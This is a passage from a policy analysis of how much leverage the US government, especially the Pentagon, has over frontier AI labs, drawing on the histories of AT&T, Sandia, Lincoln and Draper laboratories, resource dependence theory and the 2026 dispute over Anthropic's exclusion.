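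The effect of the military's lobbying is uncertain. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) attributes AT&T's escape from a breakup to the Defense Department. But if Justice officials were already offering to drop the breakup in 1953, the lobbying may have mostly strengthened a decision they were inclined to make. The Federal Communications Commission, AT&T's regulator, also told Justice officials it did not think a breakup was necessary.

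The Pentagon tried again in 1981, during the Justice Department's second suit against AT&T. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the case, and AT&T's lawyers gave the court a Pentagon paper warning that a breakup would harm national security. The judge was angry at what he saw as meddling. A task force from several cabinet departments urged President Reagan to drop the case, but William Baxter, the new antitrust chief, continued it. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local operating companies, though it kept Western Electric and Bell Labs.

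### What happened to the patents?

The free licenses covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. More than half were for uses outside telecommunications, partly because of Bell Labs' war work and its broad interest in basic science. Watzinger and colleagues used these patents to study whether a dominant company's patents hold back other inventors.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues counted how often later patents by other companies cited Bell's. An inventor cites earlier patents that the new one builds on, so a rise in citations suggests that more people were using Bell's ideas. But electronics was growing quickly, and citations might have risen anyway. In the journal version (2020), they therefore compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents that belonged to others. Citations to the two groups had followed the same trend before the settlement.

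After the 1956 consent decree made Bell's existing patents free to license, inventors cited them more. The 2017 version of the study estimated an increase of 17 percent over the first five years, or about 1,000 additional citations. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, old companies. The gap in citations between Bell's patents and the others closed around 1961, roughly when Bell's patents expired, according to the American Economic Association. The timing supports the study's explanation, since a free license has no value once a patent has expired.

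The researchers found no increase in inventions in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A small company could now build a telephone from Bell's designs, but the operating companies would not connect the phone to their lines. If the Defense Department did save Western Electric from a breakup, that may have held back invention in telecommunications. But the study can't show that a breakup would have produced more inventions, because nobody can observe what a divided Western Electric would have done.

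One objection is that AT&T was already fairly generous with its patents before 1956. History of Computer Communications notes, for instance, that AT&T had spread knowledge of the transistor. But the lawsuit had been pending since 1949 and could explain some of that generosity. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the suit with letting the commercial semiconductor industry get started.

### Who had leverage over whom?

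The Army could not have put much pressure on AT&T by threatening to cancel a missile contract, because the company would still have had its telephone income. AT&T could also have refused to manage Sandia. Truman's letter asking it to do so contained no threat and no promise of money.

The antitrust suit may still have influenced Wilson's answer. Some people have suggested that AT&T took on Sandia mainly to improve its position in court. Furman disagrees, pointing to AT&T's long record of defense work and to the government's refusal to postpone the case. That refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the case stalled until 1951 anyway. Furman was also writing an official history for Sandia while AT&T still ran it. Wilson's requests for assurance show that he had the suit in mind, but he could have been trying either to avoid new trouble or to win a favor.

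Government agencies also disagreed about AT&T. The Justice Department wanted to break it up, while the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department wanted to use it intact. AT&T gained influence by making itself valuable to agencies that then defended it against the Justice Department. The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos while the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, which suggests that a frontier lab may find similar allies.

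Like AT&T, the frontier labs have large civilian incomes, but their position is weaker than AT&T's was because they are easier to replace. Several companies sell comparable models, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude within about six months, when it could hardly have replaced Western Electric in that time.

### How an FFRDC works

An agency can set up a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The center gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government information, employees and facilities, and to other suppliers' confidential data. In return, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* section requires it to act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs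 to its sponsor.

Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center that MIT has run for the Pentagon since 1951, began with air defense. If the Air Force wanted to choose between two companies' radars, Lincoln's engineers could study both confidential designs. The companies could accept this more easily because Lincoln would not be bidding against them. Frontier labs can't offer the same neutrality when they advise the Pentagon on AI, because they sell AI themselves.

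Several rules are meant to protect this role:

- **Length:** An agreement lasts up to five years. The sponsor must review the center before renewing, and the head of the agency makes the final decision.
- **Competition:** A center may not compete with other organizations for federal contracts, except for a contract to run an FFRDC.
- **Other customers:** The agreement states whether the center may take outside work. It can work for other federal agencies only if the private sector can't supply what they need.
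- **Production:** The center may not manufacture in quantity unless Congress has authorized it.
- **Size:** Congress has long used annual defense spending laws to cap the staff-years of technical work that the Pentagon can buy from its centers.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* section also requires the two sides to agree in advance how they would divide the assets and liabilities if the relationship ended. If a sponsor no longer needs a center and no other agency wants it, the center must close.

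The Pentagon has used a rewritten version of these rules since 1 February 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, but the main terms remain. The Pentagon's supplement restricts funding for a center if one of its directors also sits on the board of a for-profit Pentagon contractor, unless the center has an approved policy on such conflicts. It also lets Lincoln and two other research laboratories compete for some work, by responding to solicitations for programs that promote research or technology transfer.

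The rules require "independence", but they protect a center from commercial interests much more than from its sponsor, which sets its mission and can decline to renew. A sponsor that dislikes a center's advice could give it less work long before the five years are up. But the regulation also encourages long relationships so that centers can attract good people and learn what the sponsor needs. After 20 years, a center may understand a weapon system better than the officers who rotate through the program office, and the agency would find the center hard to replace.

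### Draper's separation from MIT

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed the guidance systems for the Apollo Moon missions and for the Navy's Poseidon missile, which could carry several warheads to different targets. This laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*.

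On 4 March 1969, MIT students and faculty stopped work to protest against military research. A group of them then demanded a halt to all weapons work. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused but set up a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff to examine the question. *Draper at 25*, the Draper Laboratory's own history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), notes that many of the activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratories and turn them toward peaceful work rather than let them go.

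The panel also assumed that the laboratories would stay. It recommended a better balance of civilian and military research and less secrecy. In October the faculty voted to let much of the defense work continue while the laboratories looked for money for civilian projects. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Johnson warned that the laboratories might not find enough, and that MIT might then have to cut its ties with them completely.

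MIT's governing body then decided that the university should not take on new work designing weapons for operational use, but could still advance technology with military applications. During a trial year, a faculty-led committee checked each laboratory's proposals against this policy. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which MIT renamed after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, wanted to design the guidance system for the next submarine missile, Trident I. The committee doubted that the proposal complied with the policy, and MIT delayed it.

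In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln's programs complied with the policy and Draper's did not. MIT would keep Lincoln and let Draper go.

The separation took three years. The planners considered selling Draper to its employees or making it a division of a large military contractor, but chose to set up an independent nonprofit company. The government agreed to transfer its contracts from MIT to the new company, with help from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. Draper became independent on 1 July 1973.

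The Navy gave Draper overall responsibility for Trident I's guidance in 1971, while the laboratory was still a division of MIT, and deployed the missile in 1979. The work continued after MIT gave up responsibility for it, just as Sandia carried on making weapons under AT&T after the University of California withdrew. Morgan and colleagues count the separation from MIT as a benefit to Draper, because the laboratory no longer had to take decisions through the university and could earn a fee on its contracts.

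For the activists who wanted to convert Draper Laboratory, its separation from MIT was the worst outcome. While the laboratory belonged to MIT, they could argue with the people who approved its proposals. After it left, they had no more say over it than over a defense contractor like Lockheed.

### Independence, research and exit

| | Bell Labs | Sandia under AT&T | An FFRDC such as Lincoln |
|---|---|---|---|
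| Main source of money | Telephone business | Government | Government sponsor |
| Who set the research agenda | AT&T, which focused more on telecommunications after 1956 | The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors | The sponsor, within an agreed mission |
| Freedom to serve others | Limited after 1956 to communications and government work | Almost none | Only with the sponsor's permission |
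| How the private partner could leave | Decline new military contracts | Hand over to another manager | Let the agreement end or transfer the center |

Bell Labs had the most freedom to choose its research because it had its own income. Sandia and Lincoln could count on government support for long projects but had to work on what the sponsor needed. AT&T, which managed Sandia, and MIT, which managed Lincoln, could also leave more easily than a company like Lockheed Martin, since each had a main business that would continue without the laboratory.

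A frontier lab might find it harder than MIT did to separate its military work. When Draper Laboratory left MIT, it took its engineers and equipment, and the university kept its classrooms and other research. But a frontier lab's military and civilian products use much the same model. If the lab moved its classified work to a new company, that company would need a copy of the weights and, within months, a better model from the lab.

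### Could AI work take this form?

In 2021 researchers at Stanford University considered an FFRDC as one way to run a national "research cloud", a shared service that would give academics computing power and government data for AI. A center that built or tested frontier models for the Pentagon would serve a different purpose and raise harder questions.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) would require the Pentagon to establish that existing sources could not effectively meet its need before creating a federally funded research center. The Pentagon would normally have to publish a notice at least 90 days ahead and inform the White House science office. It would also have to send Congress a report on the center's purpose and wait 60 days before spending defense money to operate it.

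A center that trained general-purpose models would have trouble meeting the first requirement, because several companies already sell them. The Pentagon could make a better case for a center that tested models. If the center sold no models of its own, labs might trust it with unreleased models and the details of their safeguards, much as radar makers might trust Lincoln Laboratory with their designs. A center that trained models on secret data could also qualify if no company would do the work on terms the Pentagon could accept.

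A frontier lab could in principle run the center. An industrial company may operate an FFRDC as a separate unit, as Honeywell's subsidiary does at Sandia, and the ban on competing for federal contracts does not cover the parent company's other business. But the center would have to be free of conflicts of interest. If OpenAI ran a center that compared models for the Pentagon, Google and Anthropic would have good reason to object.

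## How much leverage does dependence give over a lab's decisions?

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts give it very little leverage over the labs. Even at its full $200 million ceiling, a contract would bring in only about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's or Anthropic's yearly revenue. The government's ability to disrupt a lab's other business gives it much more leverage. In 2026 that leverage changed release dates, the filter on one product and probably some contract terms. There is no public evidence that it changed what the labs research or how quickly they build new models.

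### Dependence and power

The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B is more dependent the more it wants something A can provide, and less dependent if it can get the same thing elsewhere. An alternative that is hard to obtain reduces B's dependence less than an easy one does.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome if it tried. A may have power that it never uses, and outsiders can see it only when A demands something that B does not want to give. A lab and the Pentagon may get along well because neither has much power over the other, or because one of them has learned not to object.

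Two parties can have power over each other at the same time. The Pentagon and Lockheed Martin badly need each other, so each can put heavy pressure on the other even if neither has a clear advantage. Two casual friends may be just as evenly matched, but they need each other less, so neither can make the other do much.

The management scholars Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied this idea to companies and other organizations. They offered several tests of dependence:

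- **Size:** How much of the company's sales or supplies come from the other side?
- **Criticality:** Could the company keep operating without them? An office spends little on electricity but can't work without it.
- **Control:** Does the other side decide who gets the thing the company needs, or how they may use it?
- **Alternatives:** How many other sources are there?

A company that depends on the government still won't always comply with it. The company has to know what the government wants, and the government has to be able to check whether the company did it. The company is less likely to give in if doing so would anger someone else it depends on, or if it controls something the government can't do without.

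Pfeffer and Salancik's evidence includes a study of American defense contractors, which the government required to take affirmative action in hiring women. Contractors that depended more on government sales gave more positive replies to women who asked about jobs. A positive reply takes little effort, so the study is better evidence that dependent companies pay attention to the government's wishes than that they will make expensive concessions.

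Later research generally supports the theory. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed every study in 29 leading journals that had cited the book since 1978. Most cited it only in passing, but the book's predictions about mergers, alliances and company boards had largely held up where researchers tested them. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, warn that much of the early evidence compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for a single company. The theory therefore helps show who has power over whom, but it can't predict how much a particular lab will yield to the government.

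### What is a $200 million contract worth to a lab?

Google, Anthropic and xAI signed two-year agreements in 2025. OpenAI signed a one-year agreement, which has since been extended to two. The $200 million ceiling works out to $100 million a year over two years.

| Company | Revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year, at the pace of November 2026 | 0.2% |
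| Anthropic | More than $47 billion a year, at the pace of May 2026 | 0.2% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Just over $400 billion in 2025 | 0.025% |
| SpaceX, xAI's parent | About $15.5 billion in 2025, by Elon Musk's forecast | 0.6% |

OpenAI's figure, from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), is annualized, meaning the company projects its recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's figure, from 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), is also annualized, though the two companies may calculate it differently. Anthropic's figure is probably too low by now, since its stock-offering documents show rapid sales growth, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

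The choice of method makes little difference here. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter. Four such quarters would total $40 billion, and the contract would be only 0.25 percent of that.

Dubach gives higher figures for the government's share of revenue in March 2026, at 5 percent for OpenAI and 2 percent for Anthropic. These figures are hard to reconcile with the known contracts. Five percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion would be $655 million, more than three times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. Dubach may be counting state and foreign governments too. Both figures are still far below the 53.7 percent he gives for Palantir.

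Dubach expects the labs to become more dependent. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for 2026, up from $1.8 billion a year earlier, and its contracts offer money-losing companies several years of steady income. He wrote that the request exceeded Anthropic's annualized revenue in February, but his own figure for that revenue, $14 billion, is slightly higher. By May, however, Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled, so the request was less than a third of it. Palantir, his main example of where the labs are heading, also became less dependent as its commercial business grew. The government's share of its revenue was 58.2 percent in 2021.

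His argument will be stronger if commercial growth stops. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not change between September and the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the previous quarter. Even at its ceiling, the 2025 contract would bring in $25 million a quarter, too little to offset much of a loss that size. A contract worth several billion a year would offset far more.

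### When should a lab give in?

Consider a lab that cares only about money. It should comply with a government demand when

C < p × L

where C is the cost of complying, L is what the lab would lose if the government punished it, and p is how much a refusal increases the chance of that punishment.

Suppose a lab with revenue of $50 billion a year bans the use of its model for surveillance, and the Pentagon wants it to drop the ban. The lab expects to lose 1 percent of its revenue if it agrees, so C is $500 million a year.

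If the Pentagon threatens only to cancel the contract, the lab stands to lose $100 million. Even if refusing raises the chance of cancellation by 90 percentage points, the expected loss is $90 million, so the lab should refuse if complying would cost it more than that.

Now suppose officials threaten to label the lab a security risk, which would frighten off contractors and other customers. The lab thinks this would cost it $3 billion. If refusal raises the chance of this by only 20 percentage points, p × L is $600 million. That gives the Pentagon more than six times as much leverage as the nearly certain threat, and the lab should comply.

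The lab must also consider whether officials might punish it even if it complies. If the chance of punishment is 20 percent after refusing and 5 percent after complying, complying lowers the risk by only 15 percentage points. That makes p × L $450 million, so refusing is again the better choice. A government that punishes companies unpredictably therefore weakens its own threats, because complying no longer makes a company much safer.

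Real labs don't care only about money, so C can include broken promises and moral objections. This helps explain why Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions for the Pentagon but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on either. Taken literally, no threat could exceed C. Saying this publicly also raised C, since the company would lose credibility if it later gave in.

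C can also fall. Emerson called one such process "cost reduction," in which the weaker side gradually changes its values so that obeying hurts less. OpenAI's removal of its ban on military uses in 2024 and Google's retreat from its limits on weapons and surveillance work in 2025 might be examples. But both companies could have changed their minds about the merits or wanted the sales. The state doesn't need to threaten a lab that no longer objects to military work, which makes this kind of influence very hard to detect.

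### How a punishment spreads

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic affects any company that uses Claude to carry out a covered Pentagon contract. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations reported that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships with little guidance on what the rules required. Some members had used Claude to help create products that don't contain it, and didn't know whether they had to redo the work.

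In March, Anthropic tried to contain the damage by telling customers that the designation applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, not to everything a Pentagon contractor does. If customers believed this, L would be much smaller, though some contractors may still avoid Claude to be safe.

The government has stronger tools that it has not used. The same 2018 law lets the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence order agencies to stop buying a product and remove copies they already have. TechNet notes that these orders require consultation with an interagency council and 30 days' notice. Such orders could create a much broader ban than the Pentagon's current one, which covers only its own contracts.

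Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the government's actions and attitude could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies give prospective shareholders broad lists of risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) says such warnings are common, especially among government contractors. SpaceX's filing also discussed the importance of strong relationships.

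The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic does not seem to have frightened investors much. The company went public in November, while the exclusion was in force, and raised $81 billion in the largest stock offering in history. Landymore reports that its $1.5 trillion valuation was slightly lower than expected, but nothing shows that the exclusion was the reason.

The dispute also brought Anthropic some new users. On 28 February, the day after the bans, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app on Apple's US store, according to LightSource. Free downloads bring in little money at first, and Anthropic earns much more from programmers and large companies. Still, a lab considering refusal should subtract any such gains from L.

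### Chips, power, land and foreign sales

The Cairo Review says labs need government support for chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets, among other things. All of these could matter more to a lab than a Pentagon contract, because it can't train or sell models without computers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, which is almost nine years of revenue at its May pace. A company with such large commitments can't easily wait out a long interruption in its sales or a delay to its data centers.

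The federal government's control over these needs varies:

- **Chips:** A lab does not need an export license to use Nvidia's chips in the United States, but a project abroad often does. OpenAI's planned data center in Abu Dhabi, announced in 2025, depends on US permission to export advanced chips.
- **Land and permits:** In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites to host them. But most data centers stand on private land, where local governments decide on zoning.
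- **Power:** Federal regulators oversee the long-distance grid and wholesale electricity markets. State regulators oversee most local utilities, so a friendly governor may be as useful to a lab as a friendly president.
- **Foreign sales:** The Commerce Department can restrict exports of a model itself, as it did with Fable 5. Here a lab has no alternative supplier of permission.

No public case seems to show federal officials withholding a chip license or building permit to change a US lab's decision about its models. But such pressure would be easy to hide, because an official could process an application slowly and the lab would find it hard to prove why.

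The government can also influence a lab through the companies the lab relies on. Amazon sells Anthropic computing power, and it reported the problem with Fable 5's safeguards to officials. The Cairo Review suggests that a few large cloud companies could become "quasi-regulators" of AI because labs need them for both training and distribution. Those companies have their own government contracts to protect, so the Pentagon could put pressure on a lab through them even if the lab sold it nothing.

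### Which decisions has pressure changed?

This table compares eight kinds of lab decision. "Strong" evidence means there is a good public record of both the pressure on the lab and what the lab would probably have done without it.

| Decision | Best-documented case | Did government pressure change it? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Anthropic gave up most of its limits for the Pentagon but kept two; OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" | Yes at Anthropic, in part; possibly at OpenAI | Strong for Anthropic; moderate for OpenAI, which also wanted the work |
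| Refusals | Fable 5 returned with a filter that blocks more requests, including some harmless ones | Yes; the reports about OpenAI's military models are disputed | Strong for Fable 5; weak for OpenAI |
| Release dates | OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 13 days late; Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for almost three weeks | Yes | Strong |
| Security | Cleared companies must accept inspections and watch for insider threats | Yes for classified work; unknown for commercial models | Moderate, because labs might have taken some of the same steps anyway |
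| Hiring | Most classified jobs must go to US citizens | Yes for those jobs; no sign of a wider effect | Moderate; the rules are clear, but the labs publish few details |
| Investors | Officials can demand limits on foreign investors in cleared companies | No public case | Weak, because officials rarely publish these decisions |
| Research agenda | Pentagon contracts name areas in which to refine models; Anthropic promised computing power for government research | Not demonstrably | Weak, because the labs may have wanted to do this work |
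| Pace of development | Officials delayed the release of finished models | No public case of slower training | Weak, because labs keep their training schedules private |

In the strongest cases of government influence, the government's role as a customer mattered little. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of an export order that would have applied even if the company had never sold anything to the Pentagon. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a request from the White House, having recently seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. Only the concessions on permitted uses came from bargaining over a contract.

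The analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) in June that the Fable 5 order could have a "chilling effect" and make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. OpenAI's limited preview later that month fits his prediction, but its talks with the administration had begun before the order.

Pfeffer and Salancik's point about checking compliance may explain part of the pattern. Anyone can see whether a lab has released a model, so officials know at once if it ignores them. They would find it much harder to check whether a lab had moved 50 researchers from one project to another. This could make pressure on research less effective, but it would also hide successful pressure from outsiders, so the empty rows are weaker evidence against influence than they seem.

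### Staff protest

Labs also depend on their employees, who can leave for a competitor. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the Pentagon contract, which was reportedly worth about $9 million. Replacing a few hundred skilled engineers would have cost much more, so the protesters had more leverage than the Pentagon.

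Later protests have achieved less. Google fired about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it dropped its ban on weapons work the following year. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to keep to the same two limits as Anthropic. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the labs by making each fear that another would give in, but OpenAI still signed its own agreement.

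The protest may still have had some effect. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms three days after signing, while facing criticism from staff and users. Outsiders cannot tell how much the staff contributed to the change. Employees of OpenAI and Google then filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs on the same side from 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and investors. The exclusion survived, but the briefs showed other labs that a company that refused the Pentagon would have allies.

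Staff probably have less power than they did in 2018, because they are more divided and the military market is larger. Google could give up one small contract then and lose little revenue, but a lab that withdrew from all military work today would leave a budget of many billions of dollars to its competitors. Employees could still have a lot of influence if enough senior researchers threatened to leave, since few people know how to build a frontier model.

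### Competitors, customers and the Pentagon's own needs

Emerson described four ways the weaker side can restore the balance. It can stop wanting what the stronger side offers, find another source, make the stronger side want what the weaker side offers more, or join with others so that the stronger side has no alternative to dealing with them.

Anthropic has used the first three methods to some extent. It accepted the loss of its Pentagon work, relied on commercial customers for revenue, and built a model that the National Security Agency reportedly used despite the ban. The fourth method failed when OpenAI, Google and xAI reached their own agreements. Labs that formally agreed on common terms could also run into antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors.

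If only one lab has an important capability, it can ask more of the government than a lab with close competitors could. That lead may not last, so the lab would do best to write its conditions into a long-term contract while it has the advantage.

SpaceX shows how mutual dependence can protect a company. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to end Elon Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel. Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, but backed down within hours. The government kept SpaceX because it had no good replacement for much of the company's work. This doesn't protect xAI directly, since the government could replace its model, Grok, with another lab's, but xAI now shares an owner with rockets that the Pentagon badly needs. The shared ownership also lets officials threaten more than an AI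 contract, because SpaceX earns far more from the government than xAI does.

Using leverage also has drawbacks for the government. The trade associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. Foreign customers may also switch to other suppliers if Washington can cut off an American model overnight. The Cairo Review predicts that this will benefit open models, especially Chinese ones. These drawbacks emerge slowly and fall partly on later administrations, so they may not restrain an official who wants a quick concession.

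A lab's corporate structure can make it harder to pressure through investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect most of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't remove the leadership for losing a government contract. They can sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive, but Anthropic's leaders can refuse government demands for longer than most chief executives could.

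### Control, purchasing or capture?

People who see creeping state control focus most on the combined effect of these measures. The Cairo Review argues that the labs will stay private but increasingly operate like regulated strategic infrastructure, with each crisis giving officials a reason to seek more authority. The R Street Institute fears that officials with a financial stake in AI companies would also influence what the models tell the public. The release delays of June 2026 support the concern, because the government obtained them without a law giving it power over releases. But the labs still decide their own research, training and most of their products, so they are far from being state enterprises.

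Others see the government as a demanding but ordinary customer. Large buyers often insist on their own terms, and a supplier can decline. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of Anthropic's exclusion, treating it as the result of a refused contract term. This view explains the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause well, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, since an ordinary customer can't forbid its other suppliers to trade with a company it has dropped.

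The third view is that the companies are capturing the state. R Street quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that officials responsible for an industry's performance gradually come to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and concluded that the best way to help passengers was to abolish it. Officials who depend on four AI labs for advice, testing and models may likewise hesitate to adopt rules that would hurt those labs.

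Resource dependence theory predicts that companies will try this. Davis and Cobb describe how a business can give up a little independence in return for support by putting people connected to a powerful customer on its board. For companies that rely on government contracts, they mention former senators and cabinet members. Labs have recruited similar people and advise the Pentagon on how to adopt AI. But a former official on a board shows only that a lab wants influence. Evidence of capture would be a policy that helped the labs at the public's expense and that officials would not otherwise have chosen.

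The best candidate for evidence that the large labs have captured the government is the unpublished framework for testing new models, which those labs have read and many of their competitors have not. But officials may have had other reasons to keep it secret. The treatment of Anthropic also counts against a simple version of the capture theory, because a captured government would be unlikely to cut off one of the country's leading labs, though it could still favor that lab's rivals. OpenAI gained a contract on the day the government banned Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI asked for the ban.

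The purchasing view therefore fits the contracts best, and the state-control view fits the export order and the broadest bans. Capture is most plausible where officials and labs write rules together in private. The dangers of state control and capture can also grow together. Companies have a strong reason to lobby an official who can make or ruin them, and a company with friends in government has a reason to want officials to keep that power.

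### How Congress could limit the leverage

Some bills would limit what the Pentagon can demand. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for killing without human authorization, for mass surveillance of Americans and for launching nuclear weapons. If it passed, a lab would no longer have to risk its business to keep the military from using its models in those ways.

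The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop the government from buying personal data it would otherwise need a warrant or other court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. If the bill became law, an "any lawful use" clause would permit less surveillance.

Neither bill would directly reduce the punishment for refusing some other demand. To do that, Congress could amend the law behind Anthropic's exclusion so that it covered only hostile or secret conduct, not a supplier's openly stated terms. The Pentagon could still stop buying from the company, but it couldn't call it a security risk for turning down a contract. This would reduce L in the condition above. A guaranteed right to notice and a quick court hearing would mainly reduce p, since officials would be less likely to carry out a threat they expected a judge to reject.

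The Pentagon could reasonably object to a narrower law, because a supplier can be unreliable without being hostile and officials may need to remove its software from other contractors' products quickly. Congress could allow quick removal from the systems at risk while protecting the supplier's unrelated business.

Other lawmakers want to give the government more power. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review describes this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy. Even so, if Congress created a legal route to nationalization, officials could threaten to use it to get concessions from a lab.

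Informal requests would be the hardest to limit, because a lab that agrees to one usually has no reason to sue. Congress could require agencies to record every request to delay, restrict or change a model and to report each one to congressional committees, in secret if necessary. Lawmakers would then at least know how often officials make these requests and how often labs agree to them.
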